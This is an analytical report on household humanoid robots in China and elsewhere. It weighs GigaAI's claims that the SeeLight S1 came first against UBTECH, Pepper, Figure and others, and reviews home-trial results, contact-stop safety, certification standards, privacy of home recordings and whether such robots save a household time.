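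Reports of the launch on 30 June differ on the number of orders. Gasgoo gives more than 10,000, TechNode more than 11,000, and UBTECH's announcement 13,361. 证券时报's *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付* also puts online and offline orders above 13,000. The lower figures may be rounded or slightly older. Even at the price of the cheapest version, 13,361 completed sales would be worth about 1.6 billion yuan, but buyers can still back out before delivery.

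UBTECH planned to ship the first robots on 16 September. On 28 September, after reports that the U1 Pro would be delayed until 30 November, a journalist from the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 asked UBTECH's shop on JD.com about the robot. A customer-service employee replied that it was on pre-sale and that none had been delivered. The same morning, UBTECH told the newspaper that the reports were wrong, that deliveries had begun, and that it was filling orders in batches in the order customers had placed them (both replies are in *仿生机器人交付延期？优必选回应*, 2026).

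Both statements could be true if the employee meant only orders from that shop, or only one version of the robot. The employee may also have had old information. UBTECH is listed in Hong Kong, so it has good reason to avoid a false statement about deliveries, and it probably had shipped some robots. But it gave no number, and no buyer has confirmed a delivery. A household delivery in late September is likely but unconfirmed, as is a delivery of the U1 Pro after 30 November.

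UBTECH also plans to give away 100 customised U1 robots in 2026, to groups including older people living alone and children growing up apart from a parent. Some of the technology is meant to recreate a particular person's face and voice. GigaAI's household trial also involves 100 robots, but UBTECH has paid orders as well, so the U1's status as a commercial product does not depend on the free robots.

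The U1 doesn't disprove GigaAI's launch claim, which is about general-purpose household robots, because the U1 is a companion that does no chores. But it casts doubt on the shorter claim that the S1 is China's first *commercial* household humanoid. UBTECH offered the U1 to individuals at fixed prices in June, whereas GigaAI has no confirmed household customer for the S1.

### Humanoids for the price of an appliance

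A Chinese family that just wants a humanoid robot can buy one for much less than an S1. In June 2026, NetEase (网易) reported a price of 9,998 yuan (about $1,480) for Bumi, a child-sized robot from the Beijing company Noetix. That is about a twentieth of the cost of assembling one S1. By then, Unitree had cut the price of its R1 to 29,999 yuan and of the larger G1 to 85,000 yuan.

These robots do different work from the S1, so their prices don't make it overpriced. Bumi, the R1 and the G1 walk, dance and entertain, and their owners steer or program them. Some buyers are researchers who want a cheap robot for experiments. None of the three does housework such as loading a dishwasher.

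Unitree introduced the G1 in May 2024 at 99,000 yuan and the R1 in July 2025, and Noetix launched Bumi that October. If "commercial household humanoid" means a humanoid that a household can buy, these Chinese robots were on sale before the S1. GigaAI could reasonably reply that a product isn't a household robot merely because some customers keep it at home.

Other Chinese companies are also taking money before they deliver. China Daily reported in September that Qiyuan Robotics expected to deliver two small robots soon. The Q1 is 88 centimetres tall and meant for companionship, entertainment and software development. The T1 can change from a wheeled humanoid for indoor use into a four-legged robot for rough ground. Qiyuan's parent company, Swancor, said its consumer-robot business had received 210 million yuan in advance payments in the first half of 2026, though some of that may have come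 from distributors rather than households.

The Q1 is small because its maker decided against building a full-sized humanoid and promising that it could do everything. A small, light robot uses less power and is less dangerous if it falls near a child, but it can't reach a kitchen counter. In the same article, Wang Feili, an analyst at UBS Securities, called the home "the most promising but more distant market". She expected factories to adopt humanoids on a large scale first, over three to five years.

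### Wakamaru and Pepper

The oldest of these household humanoids is Wakamaru, which Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began selling to households in Tokyo in September 2005. The first run was 100 robots, priced at about 1.6 million yen each (then around $14,000). Wakamaru was yellow, with two arms and wheels, and was a metre tall and weighed 30 kilograms. The company intended it mainly as a companion for older and disabled people. It could talk in a limited way, connect to the internet, remind its owner to take medicine, and call for help if something seemed wrong.

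Wakamaru's arms were for gestures, so it couldn't cook or clean. But the loose definition of "humanoid" that the S1 depends on also covers Wakamaru, so GigaAI can't consistently exclude it for having wheels. GigaAI can exclude it only by requiring that the robot do chores, which is the effect of "general-purpose" in the launch claim.

Ten years later, SoftBank sold Pepper to many more people. The robot was 1.2 metres tall, moved on wheels, and was designed to recognise its owner's emotions from face and voice. Consumer sales in Japan began on 20 June 2015, and SoftBank said the first 1,000 robots sold out in a minute. Pepper cost 198,000 yen, but a three-year contract added 14,800 yen a month for online services and 9,800 yen a month for insurance. Over three years, that came to about 1.08 million yen before tax.

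SoftBank's Pepper is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the S1 is the first commercial household humanoid. Households bought Pepper under published terms and used it at home. Its later history is a warning for companies with long order lists, because its fast early sales didn't last. Many of the robots went to shops and offices, and SoftBank paused production in 2020 after making about 27,000.

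Pepper probably struggled in part because a talking robot can amuse people for a few weeks and then have little to do. A robot that reliably did the laundry would be useful every week, so GigaAI and 1X have a good reason to treat housework robots as a separate class of product, as long as their claims specify housework.

### Which robot was ahead, and by what test

The dates below are for offers to private buyers, except in the row for the S1.

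| Robot | Date | Price | Stated use | Human help | Delivery to paying households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakamaru | On sale September 2005 | About 1.6 million yen | Company, reminders, calling for help | None for ordinary use | Number unknown |
| Pepper | On sale June 2015 | 198,000 yen plus monthly fees | Conversation, entertainment | None for ordinary use | Yes |
| Unitree G1 | On sale May 2024 | 99,000 yuan at launch, 85,000 in June 2026 | Research, performance | Owner steers or programs it | Yes, number unknown |
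| Noetix Bumi | Launched October 2025 | 9,998 yuan | Education, entertainment | Owner steers or programs it | Number unknown |
| 1X NEO | Pre-orders 28 October 2025 | $20,000, or $499 a month | Chores, conversation | 1X staff operate it remotely for some chores | None confirmed |
| SeeLight S1 | Unveiled 20 May 2026 | None set | Chores, conversation | Unclear | None confirmed |
| UBTECH U1 | Pre-orders 2 June 2026 | 119,800 to 990,000 yuan | Companionship | None stated for ordinary use | UBTECH says yes, no buyer confirmed |

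Which robot was first depends on which event counts, the territory, and whether the robot has to do chores. The next table lists a robot that came before the S1 by each criterion, though not always the earliest one.

| Event that counts | World, any use | World, chores required | China, any use | China, chores required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unveiling | Wakamaru | NEO | Unitree G1 | Astribot S1 |
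| Order from a household | Wakamaru | NEO | Unitree G1 | None confirmed |
| Paid delivery to a household | Pepper | None confirmed | Unitree G1 | None confirmed |
| Work in a home, whoever pays | Pepper | NEO, in employees' homes | Unitree G1, as a private purchase | Depends on X Square's cleaning visits |

The Astribot S1 is the most difficult precedent for GigaAI's claim, because it is Chinese and was shown doing household chores in 2024 videos. GigaAI could answer that the Astribot S1 is meant for many settings, whereas SeeLight S1 is designed for homes. That defense would work if "household" describes the intended market, but not if it describes what the robot has been shown doing.

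No company in these tables has a confirmed paid delivery of a humanoid that does chores. 1X is the closest, with prices, terms and thousands of deposits, and it would have a strong claim to be first in that class if a household received a NEO it had paid for. To compete for that claim, GigaAI would need to start selling the S1 or launch the S2 with the pre-orders it promised. GigaAI has a better chance of being first in the category in the last cell of the table, which covers work in Chinese homes regardless of who pays. Its rivals there include X Square, whose robots already clean homes with human help.

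## Other companies' robots at work in real homes

X Square Robot, a Chinese company, was sending robots into occupied homes in Shenzhen before GigaAI planned to place SeeLight S1 with any family in Wuhan. A human cleaner and an engineer came with each robot. Other companies also have the best published results from unfamiliar homes. Figure's robot completed 56% of its chores across 30 such homes, and Sunday's Memo folded laundry in 20 homes with hardly any remote help. GigaAI has published no results for the S1 from any home.

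### When the S1 reached an occupied home

In June, GigaAI claimed that the S1 was the world's first general-purpose humanoid to enter real homes. Whether that is true depends on what counts as entering, since a company could use the word for a robot that works in an empty flat, visits a family for an afternoon or stays with one for months.

房 and colleagues write that the robots were to move into residents' homes in batches from the third quarter, so the apartments in Wuhan's Optics Valley where tests began on 31 May were probably unoccupied. If so, the S1 reached an occupied home in July at the earliest, at least two weeks after the claim appeared in print on 15 June.

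The same article also states the claim more carefully, describing the planned rollout as possibly the first large-scale deployment of general-purpose humanoids in real homes anywhere. This could still prove true, because no rival is known to have a hundred housework robots in family homes. But the claim was a forecast, and it is unknown how many S1s have been placed in homes since.

### X Square's cleaning visits in Shenzhen

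X Square (自变量) launched its current control model, Wall-B, in April 2026. The company's investors include Alibaba, ByteDance, Meituan and Xiaomi. Its founder, Wang Qian, says it has more in common with language model developers than with makers of robots that run marathons.

According to 梁, X Square wanted Wall-B to improve on its previous model, Wall-A, which was a vision-language-action model. The company concluded that such models lose information between the part that sees and the part that moves. They may also copy the motion of wiping a table without understanding why they should first push back a plate near the edge. Wall-B learns vision, language, movement and physical prediction together in one network. X Square says this helps a robot predict that a cup will tip over and try something else after a failure. 梁's article closely follows the company's account and gives no success rates,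 so it is hard to say how much better Wall-B is.

X Square runs its cleaning visits with the listings site 58.com. A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan (about $22), and the robot stays switched off unless the customer agrees to use it. According to geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes*, the robots in the Shenzhen pilot wiped tables, collected debris, tied up bin bags and helped with bedsheets, while the cleaners did the work that needed more judgement. An engineer provides technical support and is responsible for safety.

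geekspin's article, apparently from June, dates the pilot's launch to two months earlier, which would be April, or March if that timing came from an older report. 梁 wrote on 6 June that the service was already being widely discussed. X Square was therefore visiting customers by early June at the latest, and probably before the S1's first tests in the Wuhan apartments. The number of homes its robots have visited is unknown.

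The 149 yuan price is what a customer would pay for three hours of ordinary human cleaning, about 50 yuan an hour. The robot adds nothing to the bill, so the price is little guide to what its work is worth. The companies presumably pay the engineer's wages themselves. Wang says the priority for now is to let people see a robot understand a task and do part of it in their home, and that proving the business model can wait. The service is closer to a commercial one than GigaAI's free trial because households pay for the visit, although what they are paying for is the cleaner's work.

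A robot that brings two people with it makes little sense as a way of saving labour. But the visits are a stricter test than GigaAI's June demonstration, because the furniture and mess are the customer's and the developers can't practise in the room for weeks beforehand. 梁 compares the robot to an intern. It may need remote assistance, put slippers in the kitchen, or stop halfway through wiping a table to "think".

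X Square builds both humanoids and wheeled robots with two arms, and it is unclear which type it sends to customers. GigaAI can't exclude the wheeled type, because the S1 is also a wheeled robot with two arms. It could more reasonably object that X Square's robot only helps with a few chores during these visits and leaves with the engineer. That would rule out X Square if "entering" a home means staying there, but 1X was already testing NEO in its employees' homes before the S1's tests began. The claim that the S1 was first in the world therefore fails unless GigaAI adds further conditions. GigaAI might still be able to claim that the S1 was the first Chinese housework humanoid to stay with families, but it would need to give a date and describe the homes.

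### The robot that took five minutes to tidy four books

eWeek linked the S1 to complaints about slow work with books and clothes and about spilled water. Those complaints come from one paragraph by Shen and Du, who cite only "some media reports" and don't name an outlet, a city or a robot.

The original report may have appeared in the Chinese magazine Vista. Just before the timings, Shen and Du cite Vista for an academic's remarks on unfinished household robots and the value of domestic labour. An article on that subject could easily have included customers' complaints. This is a guess based on the order of the paragraphs.

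The complaint about a robot that seemed to be dawdling is most likely about X Square's robot, because that robot stops to "think". However, geekspin's list of chores from the Shenzhen pilot doesn't include books, clothes or mugs.

Whichever robot it was, it took more than five minutes for four books, which is too slow for a customer who has paid for three hours. At that speed, tidying a shelf of 40 books would take at least 50 minutes. But these are users' impressions, and nobody has published the number of attempts or said whether the slowest were typical.

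### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published the most informative home test so far. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was using its Figure 03 robot to do chores there "without any new training". The robot ran a new control model called Helix 2.5.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, an account of Figure's own write-up, explains what "new" covers. Figure had trained the robot to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds using data from other places, and had collected none in the 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding didn't appear in the training data for those chores, which an AI model checked before people reviewed the results. The robot used each home's own sofa, bed and folding surface.

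Figure made 140 attempts at each chore. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results separately:

| Chore | What counted as success | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) |
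| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

An attempt failed if it ran over the time limit or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot got no credit for partial work, so leaving one toy on the floor counted the same as leaving all of them. The low score for tidying is therefore partly due to the number of toys. A robot that dealt with each of 14 toys correctly 94% of the time would clear the whole room in about 42% of attempts. It is unclear how many of the 183 failures involved safety interventions, which a family would care about much more than a forgotten toy.

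If the 420 attempts were independent, the overall rate is accurate to within about five percentage points either way. That makes it much more precise than GigaAI's results for the Maker H01.

Figure's executives also stressed that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. That is a weak claim, because the robot made an average of 14 attempts per home, and a home with 13 failures in 14 attempts would still count. Results for each home would be more useful to a buyer.

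In the published videos, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), tidying one living room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took more than five minutes. A person handed the robot the basket for the toys. If the room contained the usual 13 to 15 toys and the video ran at normal speed, the robot needed about six seconds per toy, including walking. The towels took over 75 seconds each, which is slow but much faster than ten minutes for a garment.

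Adcock also posted four hours of footage from the homes, more than most robot companies release. If a successful towel run usually takes five minutes, the 87 successful runs alone would fill more than seven hours, so the footage must be a selection or be sped up.

### Where Figure's improvement came from

Figure credits the result to Index, a collection of videos that people around the world record of their own everyday activities. Figure trained Helix 2.5 on these videos first, then on a smaller set of data for each chore. To measure the effect of Index, it trained a second model on the same chore data without the videos. That model completed about 9% of attempts, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. The comparison was blind, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), and none of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data.

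This is good evidence that videos of people can help a robot in places it has never seen. Figure also makes a bolder claim, that further improvement is predictable. It trained four models, doubling the amount of Index data for each successive one, and measured how far their predicted movements differed from recorded ones. The error fell smoothly with each doubling. Using the results from the three smaller datasets, Figure predicted the error for the largest to within 0.54% of the total change.

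The trend may well continue, but it is a trend in prediction error, not in finished chores. Whether an error spoils a chore also depends on when it happens, so a small one can still make the robot drop a towel and a large one may not matter. Figure has only two data points that connect Index to success in homes, 9% without it and 56% with it. These are not enough to estimate how much more data it would take to reach 90%.

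### Objections to the 56%

Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, the ability to cope with new places and objects, and that the robot fails nearly half the time. Zhao has an interest in saying so, because Sunday makes a rival home robot and the two companies have argued in public before. But he is right that a family couldn't leave such a robot to work alone. If it made the bed, folded the towels and tidied the toys once each, it would finish all three about one time in six.

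Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they prove that imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, doesn't generalise. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

That definition mixes up general unreliability with trouble in new places. A robot that fails just as often in its own laboratory as in a stranger's home is unreliable, but moving it hasn't made it worse. A fairer test is to compare familiar homes with unfamiliar ones, and Figure has done something similar. It trained its older model, Helix 02, on data from the place where it tested the model. Helix 02 succeeded about as often there as Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar homes. New surroundings may therefore explain less of the failure than Ensslen assumes. The comparison is imperfect, because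 Helix 2.5 might do much better than either result after some practice in the home.

Other critics questioned whether the homes resembled ones people live in. 极客公园 thought the videos still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. 爱范儿 noted that rented homes may lack everyday obstacles such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable in the sofa, and was disappointed that the test covered only three chores. It would prefer a limited trial in homes that covered 10 to 12 chores with a success rate of 80% to 90%.

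The test also covered only a small number of chores, so it is limited evidence about general-purpose robots. Figure adapted Helix 2.5 separately to each chore and used one fixed version for each. It hasn't shown that one version of the software can do whatever a family asks, but it has shown that its robot can do a practised chore in a new home, which GigaAI hasn't shown for the S1.

Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher, told 人民日报海外版 that Figure's result still needed independent confirmation and that the robot's reliability was well below what commercial use requires, though he saw clear progress. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, likewise concluded that a substantial gap remains between such tests and dependable housework.

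There is no sign that Figure has left a robot with a paying family. *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, from the investment-research site Sacra, describes Figure's commercial robots as going into factories first. The September test took place in real houses, but Figure paid the rent and chose the chores, so the conditions were closer to a formal test than to everyday use by a family.

### Sunday's Memo in 20 homes

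Sunday has the best reliability results, though only for laundry. In a test of its ACT-2 model, the robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, because Sunday's robot had to fold only one garment per attempt, while Figure's had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket.

If failures are independent, a robot that folds each garment successfully 99.1% of the time would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. Sunday's robot therefore seems much more dependable than Figure's at folding, even allowing for the longer task. But Figure's robot also had to put the towels away, and it is unclear whether Sunday ran this test in unfamiliar homes.

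Sunday's December results partly answer that question, because all 20 homes were new to Memo. They average about six folding tasks per home and 15 garments per task. That is closer to a family's weekly laundry than a basket of four towels is.

A person controlled Memo remotely for only 0.2% of the task time, an average of about seven seconds per hour. But a few seconds can be enough to free a stuck sleeve and save a task that would otherwise have failed, so the share of tasks that Memo finished without help could be well below 99.8%. The number of tasks with at least one takeover would be more informative than the share of time.

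According to Sacra, before these tests Sunday had collected data in over 500 households with gloves that record how people handle objects, and it planned to begin a trial of the robot in homes in late 2026. The gloves shouldn't count as robots in homes, since people wear them. The tests in 20 homes may have been the start of the planned trial, but Sunday's results came months after the S1's first tests, so they don't affect GigaAI's claim to be first.

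### A test in unfamiliar homes in 2025

The American company Physical Intelligence had tested robots on several chores in unfamiliar homes more than a year before GigaAI unveiled the S1. Its paper *π0.5*, published on 22 April 2025, describes a model that controls robots in homes it hadn't seen in training. The model worked in three such homes, where its chores included cleaning a kitchen, making a bed and putting laundry away. According to the explainer *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, the model planned its own smaller steps and recovered from some mistakes, and the result is real but doesn't extend to arbitrary settings.

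Physical Intelligence's tests complicate GigaAI's claim because the robots did varied chores in homes that were new to the model. GigaAI could answer that Physical Intelligence was testing software and didn't present its test robots as humanoids. That would defend the claim as worded, but the tests would still contradict its implication that nobody had previously taken a robot with general household skills out of the laboratory and into a home.

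### Preparing a robot for a home it has not seen

These companies differ most in how much they have to do before a robot can work in a new home, which largely determines how many homes they can serve. GigaAI trained its robots on site for the June demonstration. X Square sends an engineer on each visit and uses the robot's failures to improve its model. Figure and Sunday try to finish the training before the robot arrives, using recordings of people rather than of robots.

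Recordings of people are much easier to collect in large amounts. Chen Yihao, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University, told 房 and colleagues that gathering enough data for a general home robot could take about a century at the traditional pace. In September, people were uploading about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure would collect a million hours in about 20 days. GigaAI aims to have that much training data by the end of 2026.

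The two kinds of data aren't equivalent, because a video of a person folding a towel doesn't record the movements of a robot's joints. The model has to learn how to transfer the skill. Figure also discards some uploads as duplicates or attempts to cheat. Still, its result suggests that a robot can do useful work in a new home without practising there first. GigaAI also uses videos of people, and if it can't match that result, it will struggle to expand a trial of 100 homes to thousands.

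### Homes, help and results compared

The table lists the tests by date. Of the companies listed, only X Square is known to charge households for robot visits, and only Figure and Sunday have detailed results from many unfamiliar homes.

| Robot | Homes | Chores | Who pays | Human help | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's test robots, April 2025 | 3 unfamiliar homes | Cleaning a kitchen, making a bed, putting laundry away | Presumably the company | Unclear | Some successes |
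| X Square's robot, from about April 2026 | Customers' homes in Shenzhen, number unknown | Wiping tables, collecting debris, tying bin bags, helping with bedsheets | Households pay 149 yuan a visit, the price of the human cleaner | Cleaner and engineer present, sometimes remote assistance | None |
| SeeLight S1, from 31 May 2026 | Apartments in one Wuhan complex, number unknown | Folding clothes, handling tableware, tidying, carrying objects | Trial families pay nothing; an institution may have paid | Unclear | None |
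| Figure 03, September 2026 | 30 unfamiliar rented homes | Tidying toys, folding towels, making beds | Figure | Any safety intervention counted as a failure | 237 of 420 attempts completed (56%) |
| Sunday's Memo, December 2026 | 20 unfamiliar homes | Folding laundry | No sign that households paid | Remote operation for 0.2% of task time | 121 tasks with 1,860 garments |

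## Safety, privacy and usefulness in an occupied home

GigaAI says SeeLight S1 stops when it touches a person or a pet. Stopping on contact makes many collisions less harmful, but it doesn't protect anyone from hot oil or a knife. There is no sign that an independent laboratory has certified the robot. The company has explained why it wants household recordings, but not how long it will keep them or who can watch them. Whether the S1 would save a family time depends more on how much attention it needs than on how fast it works.

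### How a contact stop works

According to Gizmochina, the S1 has a "compliant control mechanism" that halts it if it accidentally touches someone while moving. GigaAI hasn't explained how the S1 detects a touch, but robot arms commonly do it by measuring torque, the turning force in each joint. The control software also calculates the torque each joint should need for the arm's position, speed and load, and compares the two:

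*r* = *τ*(measured) − *τ*(expected)

While the arm moves freely, *r* stays close to zero. If the arm presses against a child's shoulder, the measured torque rises but the expected torque doesn't. Once *r* has stayed above a threshold for a few thousandths of a second, the software treats this as a collision and stops the motors or lets the arm give way.

The threshold at which the robot stops is a compromise, because a low one makes it stop whenever a pot is heavier than expected, while a high one lets it push hard before it reacts. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits sustained force to 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the hand (ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram). Those limits are for adult workers, so a robot near toddlers should presumably have lower ones.

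"Compliant" describes how the arm behaves before it stops. Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, told 房 and colleagues that most humanoid arms drive stiffly towards a set position. If the robot's vision is off by about a centimetre, such an arm can hit the wrong thing with a force equal to the weight of tens of kilograms. A compliant arm acts more like a soft spring, whose force is its stiffness times the distance it is pushed, *F* = *kx*. For a one-centimetre error, an arm with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre pushes with 200 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre pushes with 5. These stiffness values are illustrative because GigaAI hasn't published the S1's.

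A robot can't stop instantly when it touches something. If it is rolling at half a metre per second, takes 0.05 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 9 centimetres after contact. Harder braking would shorten that distance but could tip a robot 1.67 metres tall forward.

eWeek wrote that the S1 freezes on contact with children or pets. Torque alone can't distinguish a child from a chair, so the robot probably stops for any contact it doesn't expect. Contact that it does expect is harder to handle. To wipe a table or pull out a dishwasher rack, the robot has to push against things, and a hand caught behind the rack may feel much like a stiff rack.

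### What the stop leaves uncovered

GigaAI's videos show the S1 chopping vegetables and frying eggs. These advertised tasks involve kitchen hazards, and a contact stop does little to protect against most of them.

| Hazard | Why a contact stop isn't enough | What to ask the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hot pan or soup | It can burn someone with hardly any force, and a sudden stop can spill it | Does the robot keep its distance when it carries something hot? |
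| Knife | A blade cuts skin with less force than many stops need | Can the owner switch off all tasks with blades? |
| Dropped object | The robot doesn't touch the person it hurts | How does the gripper hold on if the power fails? |
| Trapped hand or paw | A robot that freezes may keep the pressure on | Does the arm back away or go slack, and can a person push it aside? |
| Robot stuck in a doorway | The stop itself causes the blockage | Can one older person move the robot without power? |
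| Cooker left on | The robot stops but the heat doesn't | Who gets an alert, and how soon? |

GigaAI's public statements answer none of these questions for the S1.

Sensors that detect people before contact would help with several of these hazards. Chen Yihao, the Tsinghua researcher, told 房 and colleagues that a large humanoid following preset movements can't detect a person or pet approaching from behind or from the side. The centre he directs is developing a pressure-sensitive skin that stops the robot at a touch, and thin ultrasonic sensors that work like a car's parking radar and slow the robot before contact. It is unclear whether the S1 has anything similar.

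The stop also has to work when the rest of the robot fails. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleged that a malfunctioning Figure 02 had cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. Although the allegation concerns another company's robot, it is a reason to ask whether the S1's stop runs on a separate circuit from the software that moves its arms, because a stop that depends on that software can fail with it.

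The S1's wheels are a safety advantage because a wheeled robot normally stays upright when its power is cut, while a legged robot has to keep balancing and can collapse. A wheeled robot can still tip over on a threshold or when it reaches too far with a heavy load. Sun warned that a falling robot of 40 to 45 kilograms could injure someone even if its perception and decision software were safe. GigaAI has not published the S1's weight.

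Qiyuan's small Q1 robot weighs only 15 kilograms, which avoids part of this problem, and China Daily reported that it also has torque sensing and force control. In KrASIA's interview *Through Qiyuan Swancor wants to make personal robots widely affordable*, Tian Hua, head of Qiyuan's parent company, called physical safety "the bottom line" and put electrical safety next. The S1 has to be big enough to work at a cooker, so GigaAI needs to rely more on sensors and control.

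### Standards and certification

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for a robot like the S1. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. The S1 fits the mobile servant type because it moves around and handles objects for people.

ISO 13482 calls for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. With a kitchen knife, inherently safe design could mean not having the robot chop food at all. A protective measure could stop the blade whenever someone comes within a metre. A warning in the manual is the weakest option because toddlers and pets can't understand it.

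ISO is revising the standard. BSI, the British standards body, says the new edition will cover service robots in both personal and commercial use, take account of physical contact with people, and add information on functional safety, which means ensuring that a safety function still works when a part fails. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, according to its entry for that draft, *Robotics*, but had still not published the new edition in mid-2026.

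China adopted the 2014 edition as a national standard, GB/T 36530-2018. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so a company can normally sell a robot without following it. GigaAI hasn't said publicly whether the S1 complies. It may have tested the robot privately, but a family couldn't check the results.

A certificate for the S1 should name the model, the software version and the chores the laboratory tested. The software version matters because GigaAI says the robot keeps learning through use. An update that improves its folding could also change how fast it swings an arm, so somebody has to decide which updates require a new test. One solution is to keep the limits on speed and force in a separate part of the system that learning can't alter.

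In November, the overseas edition of People's Daily published a commentary asking makers of home robots to keep a one-touch off switch and let a person take over. It also called for independent assessment, and for rules on who is responsible if a robot doesn't raise the alarm after an older person falls, or delays help by misjudging the situation. The question of responsibility may well come up in GigaAI's trial, since one couple, both aged 75, asked for a robot that would remind them to take their medicine. Until the company publishes its terms, families should treat the S1 as a helper with chores and keep a separate emergency alarm.

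### What the robot records

A robot that finds cups and obeys spoken commands needs cameras and microphones. In an occupied flat, these can pick up faces, conversations, medicine bottles and the times people leave for work. The S1 also builds a three-dimensional map of each home. A robot that records eight hours a day for 90 days would collect 720 hours of recordings from one household. 房 and colleagues compare bringing such a robot home to accepting a data-collecting terminal that is always online.

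According to People's Daily Online, GigaAI promised the trial families that it would ask for their consent and use the data "solely for product research and optimization". GigaAI added in August, in the promotional text on 中华网, that it strictly follows the rules on data security and personal information.

The promise about use is broader than it sounds, because "product research" could also cover the factory robots and world models that GigaAI sells. Deleting a video also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so a family that leaves the trial after a month may get its recordings deleted and still have contributed to every later version of GigaBrain.

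GigaAI has left several other points open:

- where it stores the recordings and for how long;
- whether the cameras and microphones stay on between chores;
- whether employees or remote operators can watch live;
- how visitors, cleaners and neighbours' children can refuse;
- whether partners such as the Hubei innovation centre receive copies;
- how a family can see and delete what the robot has recorded.

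China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to keep personal information only as long as its purpose requires, and to delete it when a person withdraws consent. It also requires separate consent for sensitive information, including health data, and a parent's consent for data about children under 14. Visitors are harder to deal with, since the resident who signed the trial agreement can't consent for them. A visible recording light and a spoken "stop recording" command would at least give visitors a choice.

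Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher, told the overseas edition of People's Daily that a home robot should handle as much perception and decision-making as possible on its own computer, so that little sensitive information goes to the cloud. Liu also said that the robot should collect only the data its task requires, and that its maker should protect that data with isolated hardware, encryption, access controls and security audits.

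The S1 could probably follow the rule on local processing while it is working, since GigaAI has run a small GigaBrain model on the kind of computer a robot can carry. Chen Yingying, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, also favours this approach because it keeps the data in the home. But GigaAI wants to use the trial's recordings to improve its models, which normally requires some data to leave the home.

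The conflict between collecting useful data and protecting privacy is hard to avoid. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua professor who runs a robotics start-up, calls messy, varied household data the best ground for developing general intelligence in robots. The mess is both valuable to a developer and private because it differs from one family to the next. GigaAI could reduce the conflict by blurring faces and removing speech before anything leaves the robot, uploading only failed chores, and letting the family review each clip first. It would lose some data, but a family might agree to more recording if it could see what it was sharing.

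### Whether the S1 fits in a flat

The S1 takes up less than a square metre of floor, but a family needs to know its exact width to tell whether it will fit through their doors. China's 2011 residential design code set minimum door openings of 80 centimetres for kitchens and 70 for bathrooms, and the frame takes up part of that. A robot with a base measuring 90 centimetres on each side would cover 0.81 square metres but be too wide for either minimum opening.

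GigaAI's plans for the SeeLight S2 suggest that width is a problem. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the S2's smaller chassis would suit compact kitchens and bathrooms. If the chassis shrinks by 60% in volume and keeps its proportions, it becomes about 26% narrower, so a 70-centimetre base would shrink to about 52 centimetres. That could determine whether the robot can clean a bathroom. The model flat in Wuhan was about 150 square metres, which is large for a city apartment, so the June demonstration was a weak test of whether the robot fits in smaller homes.

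The S1's reach is also limited. If the planned 40% increase in reach would bring the S2 to 2.2 metres, the S1 reaches about 1.57 metres, which is enough for a worktop or a washing machine but too low for the upper shelves of most wall cupboards. It may be a poor choice for an older person who mainly wants help with high shelves.

Battery life is less of a worry. Eight hours on a two-hour charge should cover a day's chores in most homes, if the robot can work for that long. The planned 70% increase would bring battery life to 13.6 hours. The S2's swappable batteries would probably be more useful to a hotel than to a family, whose robot can charge overnight.

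Another way to make a robot fit is to change the home. Qiyuan's parent company, Swancor, has worked with the furniture company Shangpin Home Collection in Guangzhou on "robot-ready" homes, whose furniture and controls make objects easier for a robot to find and handle. This may suit new flats, but a family that has to replace its kitchen would pay much more than the price of the robot.

### Ten minutes of work, forty minutes of robot

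Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a chore takes a person 10 minutes and the robot 40. The robot can still save time, because the person can do something else for those 40 minutes. The household gains only if setting up, watching and putting things right take less than 10 minutes in total:

gain = 10 − *s* − *w* − *p* × *c*

Here *s* is the time spent setting up, *w* the time spent watching, *p* the chance that the robot fails, and *c* the time it takes to correct a failure. If setting up takes 2 minutes, watching takes 3, and correcting a failure takes 15 because someone has to mop the floor and then do the chore, the household breaks even on time when the robot fails one time in three.

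GigaAI's results for the Maker H01 fall on both sides of that line. At the 85% success rate for heating food after practice, the household would gain 2.75 minutes each time. At the 13% average for unfamiliar settings, it would lose about 8 minutes. If someone has to watch for the full 40 minutes, the household loses at least 32 minutes even when nothing goes wrong. A parent who doesn't trust the robot near a toddler will watch it all the time, so a safety problem also makes the robot less useful.

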